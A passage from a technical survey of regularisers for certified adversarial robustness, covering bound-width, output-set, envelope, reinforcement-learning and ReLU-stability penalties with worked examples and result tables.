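Changing the bias of a neuron that is always on does not change any widths. For an unstable neuron, however, the interval after the ReLU runs from zero to the neuron's upper bound u, so its width is u. Lowering the bias by a small amount reduces this width by the same amount and narrows every later interval that depends on it. The width reaches zero when the neuron is off for the whole box.

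In the small network at ε = 0.5, the second hidden neuron has the interval [−0.2, 1.8] before its ReLU. Lowering its bias by 1.8 makes its output zero throughout the box. This reduces both output widths from 3.8 to 2.0 and the squared-width penalty from 44.1 to 20. But both outputs now equal the first hidden neuron's value, so the two classes tie at every point of the box.

This change does not affect the worst-case loss. With separate output intervals, the lower bound of the first score stays at 0.2 and the upper bound of the second stays at 2.2. With merged intervals, the certified margin stays at zero. Only the loss on the unperturbed input increases, from 0.18 to 0.69. With κ = 1/2, this increase adds about 0.26 to the total loss, while the reduction in the penalty lowers it by 24.

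A penalty on hidden widths rewards this shortcut more directly than plain IBP training, which already produces many dead neurons. Morawiecki and colleagues report that their penalty made hidden widths a few orders of magnitude smaller than plain IBP did on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, yet the final verified errors differ by a few points in either direction. They concluded from the link between hidden widths and failed training that verified error is highly correlated with the widths. The table offers little support for this correlation among networks that converged, and dead neurons or rescaled layers could explain much of the reduction in width.

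### Width over a whole input domain

Tsay proposed a similar penalty for a problem in mathematical optimisation. Engineers often train a small network, called a surrogate, to imitate a function that takes a lot of computation to evaluate, then search for the input that minimises the network's output. A solver can do this search exactly if the ReLU network is written as a mixed-integer program, the encoding that some complete verifiers also use.

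For an unstable neuron with input z between L and U, the program has an on/off variable a and requires the output h to satisfy

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ z − L(1 − a), h ≤ Ua.

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and a = 0 forces h = 0. To avoid trying every combination, the solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that is easier to solve. This relaxation allows values of h that the ReLU cannot produce. If L = −1 and U = 1, it allows any h from 0 to 0.5 at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs zero. If the bounds are −0.1 and 0.1, the largest h allowed at z = 0 is 0.05. Narrower bounds therefore give the solver better estimates, and a neuron whose bounds lie on one side of zero needs no on/off variable.

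Tsay's bound-width penalty is the average width over all N hidden neurons, measured before the ReLU:

R = (1/N) Σⱼ (Uⱼ − Lⱼ).

Training minimises the mean squared prediction error plus λR. IBP computes the bounds over one fixed box that contains every input the surrogate will ever receive. For the Himmelblau function, a standard test problem with two inputs, the box spans −5 to 5 in each input. R therefore depends only on the weights and biases, and computing it takes one IBP pass per training step, however many examples the step uses. Training with this penalty took 1.4 to 2.5 times as long as training without a penalty, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 times for L1.

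R leaves out the output layer, so rescaling a network's layers could lower R without helping the solver. Training did more than rescale Tsay's networks, because the number of unstable neurons fell sharply, and rescaling alone cannot reduce that number.

Two other penalties measure what the average width does not. One, the stable-neuron term, averages min(−L, U) over the neurons, where L and U are a neuron's lower and upper bounds, and counts stable neurons as zero. For an unstable neuron, this is the smallest shift that would stop its interval from crossing zero. For the interval [−0.2, 1.8] it is 0.2, and the smallest correction is to raise the lower bound and keep the neuron on, whereas pushing the neuron off would reduce the width penalty.

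The relaxation-gap term measures how far the relaxation can lower the output at a training input. It is the true output minus the lowest output that the relaxed program allows with that input fixed. In the small network with the bounds for ε = 0.5, the second hidden value at the original input is 0.8, but the relaxation allows 0.9. The second output could then be 0.3 instead of 0.4, so the gap is 0.1. The gradient comes from the solver's dual variables, which give the sensitivity of the optimum to each constraint. Tsay treats L and U as constants in this step, which omits part of the gradient, and adds the width penalty to compensate, with equal weights in place of the true sensitivities. Solving linear programs during training is slow, and runs with the gap term took 4 to 11 times as long as unpenalised ones.

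### Solve times against L1 and no penalty

Tsay first trained surrogates for three functions of two variables. Without a penalty, nearly all 125 hidden neurons of the deepest networks were unstable, and the solver timed out at 1,800 seconds. With the width penalty at λ = 0.001, between 51 and 67 neurons were unstable and the average solve times were 0.23, 0.17 and 2.46 seconds. Tsay reports a speed-up of up to four orders of magnitude. The squared error on test data at λ = 0.001 was 1.75 times that of the unpenalised networks. At λ = 0.0001 it was only 0.78 times that of the unpenalised networks, but one of the three problems took 470 seconds to solve.

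L1 did badly in this comparison, multiplying the test error of the deepest networks by 33 even at its weakest setting, λ = 0.0001. However, Tsay's L1 term is a sum over all weights while the width term is an average, so the same λ does not make the two penalties equally strong. A weaker L1 penalty might have preserved accuracy, but the experiments did not include one.

A second set of experiments allows a fairer comparison. The surrogates predict the distribution of costs when choosing which of 50 facilities to open for 50 customers. The table gives results for networks with five hidden layers. For each penalty, it uses a weight that kept the prediction loss close to or below its unpenalised value.

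| Penalty | λ | Prediction loss (× 100) | Unstable neurons, of 125 | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.06 | 125.0 | 702 s |
| L1 | 0.0001 | 2.87 | 103.7 | 0.61 s |
| Bound width | 0.01 | 2.86 | 18.9 | 0.19 s |
| Stable neuron | 0.01 | 2.86 | 29.9 | 0.34 s |
| Relaxation gap | 0.0001 | 3.07 | 125.0 | 104 s |
| Width and gap | 0.001 | 2.91 | 48.4 | 0.39 s |

The width penalty made the solver about 3,700 times faster than no penalty, but L1 alone gave most of that speedup. At equal accuracy, the solver was about three times faster with the width penalty than with L1. The width penalty is also easier to tune. Its prediction loss stayed between 2.86 and 2.98 for all three weights tested, while L1 at λ = 0.01 raised the loss to 34.60 because the network had become almost constant. Such a network is very quick to optimise but useless, so solve times are hard to interpret without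 the prediction loss.

The width penalty's advantage over L1 was greater on larger networks. For a function of five variables and networks with 250 hidden neurons, average solve times with L1 ranged from 698 to 1,153 seconds across its three penalty weights. The width penalty at its weakest setting reduced the average to 3.81 seconds, with 94 unstable neurons. Judging by the gradient, this may be because L1 does not put more pressure on the network weights whose effect later layers multiply, and that effect grows with the number of layers and neurons.

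### Relevance to adversarial robustness

Tsay did not measure robustness to attacks. The surrogates output numbers rather than classes, so they have no certified margin. The box is also the whole input domain, which is much larger than the boxes used in certified training. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, it would be a box with ε = 0.5 around a uniformly grey image, whereas certified training on CIFAR-10 typically uses ε = 8/255 or less around each photograph.

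Part of the benefit would carry over. IBP never gives a wider interval for a box than for a larger box containing it, so a neuron that is stable over the whole domain is stable around every input, and a complete verifier never has to split on it. But such a neuron is either linear over the whole domain or always zero. In the facility problem, with the width penalty, about 106 of the 125 neurons were stable over the whole domain, and the rest were enough to predict the costs. An image classifier probably needs many neurons that are on for some images and off for others. Robustness to small changes requires only that these neurons rarely switch within the small box around one image. The 2019 penalty encourages this by measuring widths around each training example.

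Tsay describes the total width across hidden neurons as an objective "with no analog in the certified training literature". The loss of Morawiecki and colleagues, which Tsay does not cite, is a counterexample. It penalises the widths of all hidden layers in classifiers, with the stated aim of certified robustness. It differs from Tsay's objective in squaring the widths rather than averaging them and in including the outputs, but both penalise the hidden bounds directly. Shi and colleagues also added a term during warm-up that explicitly tightens certified bounds, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* computes a regulariser from hidden bounds. Tsay's contribution is better described as bringing width penalties to surrogate optimisation, measuring their effect on solve times, and combining them with a penalty on the relaxation gap.

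## Penalties on the size of the output set and on the margin

A penalty on the width of the bounds at hidden layers can narrow every interval without helping the network distinguish the classes. Several methods therefore apply the penalty at the output. Some shrink the whole set of scores that the bounds allow, while others act only on the margin, the difference between the correct class's score and the scores of the other classes.

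### A certificate as a regulariser

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, trained networks with one hidden layer to improve their own certificates. Their method limits how fast a lead can fall. If f is the correct class's lead over a rival, then at every point x′ of the box

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε · max ‖∇f‖₁,

where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives and the maximum runs over the box.

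For a ReLU network, the gradient is Wᵀ diag(v) s, where W is the first weight matrix, v is the difference between the two classes' rows of the last weight matrix, and s has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. Raghunathan and colleagues let each entry of s take any value between 0 and 1, regardless of the input. This loosens the bound but makes a single value hold for all inputs. Finding the exact maximum is still hard, so they use a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices whose optimum is never below the true maximum.

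In the small network of the earlier sections, v = (0, 2) and the gradient is 2s₂ · (1, −1), so the maximum of ‖∇f‖₁ is 4. The semidefinite program also gives 4, so the certificate holds up to the exact limit of ε = 0.4.

The training loss adds these bounds, one for each pair of classes i and j, to an ordinary classification loss:

L = ℓ + Σ λᵢⱼ · (semidefinite bound for i and j).

Solving the programs at every training step would be slow, but each has a dual form in which any values of certain auxiliary variables give a valid bound. Training adjusts these variables together with the weights, and the main computation is finding the largest eigenvalue of one matrix per pair of classes. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so each step picks one class at random and updates only its nine pairs.

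On MNIST, a network with 500 hidden neurons had a clean error of 4.2%, and its certificate guaranteed that no attack at ε = 0.1 could cause errors on more than 35% of the test images. PGD caused errors on 15%. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained networks with penalties on two standard norms of the weight matrices. On those networks, PGD caused errors on more than 35% of the test images, the most that the certificate allowed for the first network.

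The certificate worked well only on the network trained for it. Kolter and Wong supplied a network of the same architecture trained on their own bound, which is based on linear programs.

| Network trained on | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound on error | Linear-program bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-program bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Both networks are fairly robust, but each bound is almost useless on the other network because training made each network easy to verify by one particular method.

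Raghunathan and colleagues first gave every pair of classes the same weight λ. They then weighted each pair by how often it limited the certificate for a training image. This concentrated the penalty on the classes most likely to outscore the correct one, and improved both the certificate and the error under PGD.

### Zonotopes and the F-radius

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, penalise the size of the whole output set. They enclose it in a zonotope, which consists of a centre c and a list of vectors called generators, g₁ to g_q. The zonotope contains every point

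c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q, with each βᵢ between −1 and 1.

The input box is a zonotope with centre x and one generator of length ε along each coordinate. A linear layer maps the centre c to Wc + b and each generator g to Wg. This step is exact because the generators keep their signs and can cancel in later layers, whereas IBP takes absolute values at every layer.

In the small network at ε = 0.1, the generators start as (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The first layer turns them into (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), and the second into (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). The output centre is (2.0, 0.4), so the scores lie in [1.8, 2.2] and [0.2, 0.6]. These are the true ranges, and they are half as wide as the IBP intervals.

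An unstable ReLU with input z between l and u bends the set, so a zonotope cannot represent the result exactly. Koller and colleagues approximate the ReLU by the line mz with slope m = u/(u − l). The true output lies above this line by at most e = −ul/(u − l). They therefore multiply the neuron's centre and generator entries by m, add e/2 to its centre and append a new generator of length e/2 to cover the error. In the small network at ε = 0.5, the second hidden neuron has m = 0.9 and e = 0.18. The output intervals are [0.92, 3.10] and [−0.70, 1.48], both of width 2.18, compared with 3.8 for IBP and 2.0 for the exact ranges.

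The volume of a zonotope takes too long to compute, so the method measures size by the F-radius. With n outputs, this is

F = (1/n) · √(sum of the squares of all generator entries).

The training loss is

L = (1 − τ) · ℓ(c, y) + (τ/ε) · F,

where ℓ(c, y) is the cross-entropy at the centre of the output set and τ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. In the small network at ε = 0.1, F is ½√(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.14. With τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 1.41 = 0.31.

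The F-radius is related to bound width but can differ from it considerably. Half the width of a score's interval is the sum of the absolute generator entries for that score, while the F-radius adds their squares. One entry of 1 and a hundred entries of 0.1 contribute equally to the F-radius, but they give half-widths of 1 and 10. The penalty therefore penalizes small effects from many pixels relatively lightly, although Goodfellow and colleagues attributed much of the vulnerability to attacks to such effects.

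### The gradient set

The derivative of F with respect to a generator entry is proportional to that entry. Koller and colleagues combine the derivatives for the centre and the generators into another zonotope, the gradient set, which assigns a gradient to every point of the output set. At the output c + Σβᵢgᵢ, this gradient is the ordinary loss gradient at the centre plus a positive multiple of Σβᵢgᵢ. Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, which moves the whole set towards the right answer and each output towards the centre in proportion to its distance from the centre. In the small network at ε = 0.1, the penalty pulls the outputs (2.2, 0.6) and (1.8, 0.2) towards the centre (2.0, 0.4). IBP training backpropagates only the gradient at the worst output.

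The weights only ever receive a single gradient, although Koller and colleagues present the gradient set as the first of its kind. For each linear layer, their method multiplies the derivatives for the centre and generators by the layer's input centre and generators, then adds the products. By the chain rule, the sum is the ordinary gradient of L. The width penalty of Morawiecki and colleagues could be described in the same way, with an interval's radius in place of the generators. Koller and colleagues' method differs in its tighter sets and its measure of their size.

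### Small sets without larger certified radii

The main experiments use a six-layer convolutional network and three baselines. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that pushes the decision boundary away from the data. SABR is a variant of IBP training that propagates a smaller box inside the box of allowed inputs. The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD, and accuracy certified by a single zonotope pass without branch and bound. TinyImageNet consists of small photographs in 200 classes.

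| Clean / PGD / certified accuracy, % | TRADES | IBP | SABR | Set-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 99.4 / 98.4 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 96.3 / 95.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 / 92.8 | 98.8 / 97.5 / 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 83.0 / 67.4 / 0.0 | 46.5 / 42.1 / 36.8 | 54.2 / 48.0 / 40.0 | 63.9 / 55.2 / 37.8 |
| SVHN, ε = 0.01 | 91.3 / 78.3 / 0.0 | 72.3 / 61.3 / 46.9 | 81.8 / 63.3 / 12.6 | 82.7 / 72.4 / 39.6 |
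| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 28.1 / 19.8 / 0.0 | 9.6 / 8.8 / 2.9 | 13.7 / 12.5 / 3.7 | 16.7 / 14.8 / 0.02 |

Set-based training had higher clean accuracy than IBP and SABR on all four data sets, and higher accuracy under PGD. It had the highest certified accuracy only on MNIST, where its lead of 0.3 points over IBP is smaller than the spread between runs. It certified almost no images on TinyImageNet.

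The choice of verifier affects these figures. IBP-trained networks can be much easier to certify with IBP than with linear relaxation, so a zonotope pass may give them a lower certified accuracy than IBP would. A complete verifier might also raise the set-based network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is 17 points below its PGD accuracy. The IBP baseline also looks weak. At the same radius on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues' network had a clean accuracy 24 points higher and a certified accuracy 7 points higher, using IBP alone for certification. Koller and colleagues used smaller networks than most of the literature and averaged the best three of five runs, whereas other papers often report only their best result.

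Another experiment varied τ on CIFAR-10 with a three-layer network. Certified accuracy rose from 32.0% at τ = 0 to 41.6% at τ = 0.1, then fell to 36.1% at τ = 0.3. Clean accuracy fell throughout, from 61.4% to 54.9% and then 45.6%. At τ = 0.1, the three-layer network had higher certified accuracy than the six-layer network in the table, which was trained with τ of only 0.005. The main comparison may therefore have used too weak a penalty to maximise certified accuracy.

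Certified accuracy is still 32.0% at τ = 0, so the size penalty is not its only source. The centre of the output set includes half of every ReLU's approximation error, so loose bounds can raise the ordinary loss too. To save memory, Koller and colleagues also shrink the input set during training. They centre it on the average of several adversarial examples and use the attacks' directions as generators, which resembles adversarial training. The smaller set does not contain the whole box, but verification still covers the whole box.

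On MNIST, set-based training produced output sets less than half the size of those from IBP and SABR, but its certified radii were no larger on average. By a measure based on interval size, the average output set size was 1.85 for set-based training, 4.77 for IBP and 5.26 for SABR. The largest perturbation radius that could be certified, averaged over 1,000 test images, was 0.178, 0.186 and 0.179 respectively. Rescaling of the last layer could explain part of the reduction in output set size.

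The tighter sets also take longer to compute. An epoch on MNIST took 61 seconds, compared with 20 for IBP training and 6 for ordinary training, because every input pixel and every unstable neuron can add a generator. In a separate test on MNIST, replacing the zonotopes with IBP intervals while keeping the size penalty lowered the certified accuracy from 97.1% to 96.0%.

### Polyhedral envelopes

Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, penalise a lack of distance instead of size. They use linear relaxation to find, for each rival class j, a linear function that stays below the correct class's lead throughout the box:

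lead over j at x′ ≥ Uⱼ·x′ + pⱼ.

The points where the right-hand side is zero form a hyperplane in the input space. Inputs on the safe side of all these hyperplanes form a polyhedron, and the part of it that lies inside the box cannot contain an adversarial example. Liu and colleagues call its boundary a polyhedral envelope. If distance means the largest change to any coordinate, the signed distance from x to hyperplane j is

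dⱼ = (Uⱼ·x + pⱼ) / ‖Uⱼ‖₁.

It is negative if x lies on the wrong side. The prediction is safe up to a radius of ε or the smallest dⱼ, whichever is less.

In the small network at ε = 0.5, the lower line h = z for the unstable neuron gives a lead of at least 2x₁ − 2x₂. This bound is 1.6 at the original input and ‖U‖₁ is 4, so d = 0.4. A test of the whole box at ε = 0.5 fails and gives no other information, but the envelope certifies the prediction up to a radius of 0.4. On CIFAR-10, between 10% and 20% of the test images failed the ordinary test but could still be certified this way for a useful radius.

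The certified margin from the same linear function is (dⱼ − ε)‖Uⱼ‖₁, so it is positive exactly when the hyperplane lies outside the box. The penalty acts when a hyperplane is closer than a chosen distance α:

γ · Σ max(0, 1 − dⱼ/α).

The sum runs over the T rivals with the smallest distances, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the penalty for the small network is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. It falls to zero once d reaches 0.5 and stays there for larger d. Liu and colleagues designed it this way to avoid constraining the network more than necessary.

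Computing the linear functions takes a lot of time and memory, so they compute the penalty for only a random part of each batch and leave it out early in training, when the bounds mean little. They describe the remaining overhead as negligible compared with the state of the art.

A second version of the method adds adversarial training. It averages the ordinary loss on the original images and on PGD examples, and measures each distance from the PGD example. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 for a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. A complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming determined the certified accuracy. The envelope penalty used either CROWN-style bounds or faster, looser bounds inspired by IBP.

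| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 53.3% | 41.2% |
| CROWN-IBP, which combines IBP with linear relaxation | 41.7% | 34.6% |
| Wong and Kolter's worst-case loss from linear relaxation | 60.7% | 52.0% |
| Envelope penalty, CROWN-style bounds | 60.8% | 47.3% |
| The same with adversarial training | 71.1% | 51.6% |
| Envelope penalty, IBP-inspired bounds | 70.7% | 45.1% |
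| The same with adversarial training | 73.3% | 52.1% |

The best version's certified accuracy was only 0.1 points higher than that of Wong and Kolter's method, but its clean accuracy was 12.6 points higher, matching the 73.0% of plain adversarial training. Adversarial training contributed much of the improvement. With CROWN-style bounds, adding it to the envelope penalty raised clean accuracy by 10 points and certified accuracy by 4.

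The two IBP baselines were at a disadvantage because Liu and colleagues trained them on random parts of each batch too. They acknowledge that this greatly hurt both methods on CIFAR-10. They cite a published network of the same architecture, trained without this shortcut, that reached 47.4% certified accuracy, which is closer to their best result but still below it.

On MNIST, the envelope penalty's advantage over published CROWN-IBP networks depended on the perturbation radius. Combined with adversarial training and CROWN-style bounds, the penalty lowered the verified error from 3.90% to 3.52% at ε = 0.1. The two methods were nearly equal at ε = 0.3, and the envelope penalty did worse at ε = 0.4, with an error of 20.12% against 18.58%. A larger box makes more neurons unstable, which loosens the linear functions. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that losses based on linear relaxation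 are harder to optimise at large radii.

As with Raghunathan and colleagues' networks, the guarantees depended on the verifier. IBP certified at most 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 test images for any network trained with the envelope penalty, even when the training bounds were inspired by IBP.

### All directions or only those that change the label

Changes that do not change the small network's predictions affect the three penalties differently. Two such changes, both covered in the discussion of width, are multiplying the last layer's weights by ten and adding 100 times the first hidden value to both scores. The table gives the value on which each penalty is based, at ε = 0.1.

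| Small network | F-radius | Semidefinite bound on the lead's gradient | Distance to the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Last layer multiplied by ten | 1.41 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Common term added to both scores | 10.1 | 4 | 0.4 |

The F-radius counts all movement of the scores equally, so it also penalizes movement that cannot change the network's answer. The semidefinite bound depends only on differences between scores, but it covers every pair of classes, including pairs that do not involve the correct one. Both values grow with the scale of the scores, and both penalties still apply once an input is safe. The envelope distance, like the Lipschitz certificates, does not depend on scale.

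This selectivity helps to explain why the envelope penalty preserved so much clean accuracy, although Koller and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did not test their methods against each other. Their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 can be roughly compared, using certified accuracies computed with a single pass of each paper's own bounds. The best envelope networks reached clean accuracies of 71% to 73% and certified accuracies of 42% to 43%, compared with 63.9% and 37.8% for the six-layer set-based network. The architectures, verifiers and use of adversarial training all differ, so the gap cannot be attributed to the penalties alone.

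A penalty can be selective only if we know which output is correct and which outputs compete with it. A network that controls a motor by returning a number has no competing classes, and any change in its output can matter. Reinforcement learning includes problems of both kinds.

### Choosing among discrete actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. A deep Q-network estimates the Q-value of each available action, which is the total future reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. An attacker who slightly alters the observation may cause the agent to take a worse action.

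RADIAL-RL, the method of Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, uses IBP to bound every Q-value. Its penalty compares the action a that the agent took with each alternative b:

Σ_b D_b · max(0, upper bound of Q(b) − lower bound of Q(a) + D_b/2),

where D_b is the amount by which Q(a) exceeds Q(b) on the original observation, or zero if it does not. The maximum measures how far the two intervals overlap, with a required gap of D_b/2. Multiplying by D_b makes the penalty small when the two actions are almost equally good, because swapping them does little harm. Training treats D_b as a constant and mixes the penalty with the usual loss, using the same weights κ and 1 − κ as IBP training.

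If the small network's scores were Q-values, the first action would lead by D = 1.6. At ε = 0.1, the overlap term is 0.8 − 1.6 + 0.8 = 0, so there is no penalty. At ε = 0.5, it is 2.2 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 2.8, and the penalty is 1.6 × 2.8 = 4.48. If the intervals are far enough apart, the penalty is zero regardless of their width.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tried minimising an upper bound on the usual loss over the box, the counterpart of worst-case loss in classification, but the overlap penalty worked better for Q-networks and for another algorithm with discrete actions. They tested their agents on Atari games, simulated robots and procedurally generated games. They report that the agents withstood perturbations up to five times stronger than earlier methods could, and that training took between a tenth and a half as much computation as one leading method.

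The overlap penalty has no true label to use, so it treats the agent's current choice as correct. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) argues that this can push training in the wrong direction when that choice is not the best one. It also argues that loose bounds make the constraint too strong, and reports that training at larger radii markedly reduced the reward RADIAL's Q-learning agents earned without an attack. The paper's own method kept performance up at those radii.

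*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that ordinary agents could be more robust than RADIAL agents to changes in brightness, contrast and rotation. Such changes may alter many pixels by more than ε, which would put them outside the box that the certified bounds cover.

### Controlling a continuous action

The overlap penalty does not work for continuous actions, such as the thrust of a rotor. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) penalises the size of the action set instead. The method trains an actor network, which chooses the action, and a critic network, which estimates the action's future reward. The actor receives a box of possible observations, represented as a zonotope, and returns a zonotope of possible actions. The environment executes the action at the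 centre of the returned zonotope.

The penalty on the actor is proportional to the logarithm of the action set's width in each dimension, divided by ε. A second version also propagates the sets through the critic and penalises the width of its output. For the critic, with centre c, target reward y and output width Δ, the loss is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε) · ln Δ.

Because of the logarithm, halving a width from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the loss as much as halving it from 2 to 1. The logarithm also has no lower limit, so a critic that returned the same value for every input would have zero width and an infinitely negative loss. The balance between width and accuracy therefore depends on how training proceeds as well as on the weight η.

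The size of the output set matters in control because a wider set of actions leads to a wider set of next states, which widens the next set of actions. Wendl and colleagues enclosed all the states a system could reach over time and computed a guaranteed lower bound on the total reward. Their tasks were navigating around an obstacle, balancing a pendulum and flying a quadrotor in one or two dimensions, and their networks had two hidden layers. Agents trained with the size penalty could be verified for perturbations up to nine times larger than the other agents could. Training against individual attacks helped against those attacks but did not improve the guaranteed reward over ordinary training.

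Unlike the classifiers, the set-based agents were easier to verify than standard ones with several tools. On the navigation task, the zonotope-based tool used in training took 2.0 seconds to verify the set-based agent and 423 seconds to verify the standard one. A CROWN-based tool took 21 seconds for the set-based agent and 130 seconds for the standard one. Two other tools verified the set-based agent but failed on the standard one. Training may adapt less to the quirks of one verifier when networks are this small and have only a few continuous outputs.

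The penalty made some agents cautious. The most robust quadrotor flew more slowly and reached its goal later, and such agents could earn less reward than standard ones when perturbations were small or absent. Penalising only the action set took about 1.5 to 1.9 times as long as standard training, while including the critic took 4 to 5 times as long. Existing tools could not verify the more complex robot simulations, so Wendl and colleagues tested an agent there only with random noise and attacks. Their main comparisons leave out RADIAL-RL, which for continuous actions minimises an upper bound on the usual loss, so their experiments do not show whether a size penalty gives better guarantees in control than training on that worst-case bound.

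## Penalties on unstable neurons and loose relaxations

A penalty on the width of the interval before the ReLU does not depend on where the interval lies relative to zero, but that position determines whether a verifier has to approximate the neuron or split it into two cases. Several training methods therefore penalise instability itself, as Tsay's stable-neuron term does, or the error from linear relaxation at unstable neurons.

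### The triangle around an unstable neuron

If a ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its linear relaxation encloses its graph in a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle's area, −lu/2, and its height at z = 0, −lu/(u − l), measure the relaxation's error.

In the small network at ε = 0.5, the second hidden neuron has the interval [−0.2, 1.8], so its triangle has an area of 0.18. An interval of the same width centred on zero, [−1, 1], would give an area of 0.5. The area is zero when either end of the interval reaches zero, however far away the other end is.

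The error at a neuron matters only to the extent that the neuron influences the output. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, apply this idea to choosing which neuron a branch-and-bound verifier should split next. Their rule multiplies the triangle's height by a dual variable, which measures how strongly the neuron's upper line affects the output bound, and favors neurons with a high product. On one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, verification averaged 113 seconds per image with this rule and 128 seconds with a leading rule that computes extra bounds before each choice.

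The amount of computation that splitting requires depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

### Rewarding stable neurons

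A neuron is stable when l and u have the same sign, so the product sign(l) · sign(u) identifies stable neurons. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which makes it useless for training. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function, the ReLU stability loss or RS loss:

−tanh(1 + lu).

The training loss combines adversarial training on PGD examples with a weighted sum of the penalty over the ReLUs. The table compares the penalty with the width and the triangle's area for five intervals.

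| Interval before the ReLU | Width | RS loss | Triangle area |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, 3] | 6 | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| [−1, 1] | 2 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| [−0.2, 1.8] | 2 | −0.56 | 0.18 |
| [0.1, 2.1] | 2 | −0.84 | 0 |
| [−2.1, −0.1] | 2 | −0.84 | 0 |

Changing the bias moves both ends of the interval together, and the RS loss falls fastest towards the nearer stable state. In the small network at ε = 0.5, raising the second hidden neuron's bias by 0.2 keeps it on, which lowers its RS loss from −0.56 to −0.76 and removes the triangle. The squared-width penalty of Morawiecki and colleagues would rise from 44.1 to 48, because the ReLU would no longer cut off part of the interval, so that penalty favours switching the neuron off instead.

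Because the tanh function is flat at its ends, the RS loss does almost nothing to stabilize neurons that are far from stable. For the interval [−3, 3], the loss is close to its maximum, but its gradient is only about a millionth of the gradient for [−1, 1]. The L1 weight decay that Xiao and colleagues also used does keep narrowing such intervals.

The bounds l and u come from interval arithmetic, which identifies every unstable neuron but also labels some stable ones as unstable. For their smaller networks, Xiao and colleagues refined this method by cancelling terms that pass through always-on neurons. This refinement would give the exact output ranges in the small network at ε = 0.1. On their MNIST networks, it overcounted the unstable neurons in the third layer by less than 37%, compared with 129% for ordinary interval arithmetic.

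### Faster proofs and weaker networks

Much of the speed-up came from changes other than the RS loss. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Xiao and colleagues first tested a network trained with PGD alone, using an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming with a limit of one hour per image. It certified 19% of 100 images and took almost 50 minutes per image on average. They then added L1 weight decay, set very small weights to zero, and simplified ReLUs that were nearly always in the same state. With a limit of two minutes per image, the verifier certified 91.58% of the test images and took 6.43 seconds per image on average. Adding the RS loss reduced the average to 0.49 seconds.

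The RS loss made verification 4 to 13 times faster across three radii on MNIST, and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. The next table shows its effect on accuracy, with the other improvements included in both columns.

| Clean / PGD / certified accuracy, % | Without RS loss | With RS loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.94 / 95.12 / 91.58 | 98.68 / 95.13 / 94.33 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 98.40 / 93.14 / 86.45 | 98.10 / 93.14 / 89.79 |
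| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 97.75 / 91.64 / 77.99 | 97.33 / 92.05 / 80.68 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 64.64 / 51.58 / 45.53 | 61.12 / 49.92 / 45.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 50.69 / 31.28 / 7.09 | 40.45 / 26.78 / 20.27 |

On MNIST, the RS loss raised certified accuracy by about three points with almost no downside. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it nearly tripled certified accuracy, but clean accuracy fell by 10 points and accuracy under PGD by 4.5. A timeout counts as a failure, so most of the gain came from more proofs finishing in time. The true robust accuracy lies between 7.09% and 31.28% for the network trained without the RS loss, and between 20.27% and 26.78% for the one trained with it. The network trained without it may be more robust, and a faster verifier could reverse their ranking by certified accuracy.

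Larger networks remained hard to certify. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a larger network trained with the RS loss was slightly more accurate than the small one under PGD attack, but its certified accuracy on the first 1,000 test images was only 59.60%.

Xiao and colleagues designed the loss to work with any training procedure and any exact verifier, although they tested it with only one verifier. Shi and colleagues cite later work in which the loss did not improve certified training.

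### Penalising the triangle's area

De Palma and colleagues penalise the area directly. Their method, IBP-R, rests on the idea that a network is easy to verify if it is robust by a wide margin and if the relaxation describes it accurately. After the warm-up, the training loss is

L = ℓ(f(x′), y) + ρ · Σ (triangle areas) + λ‖θ‖₁,

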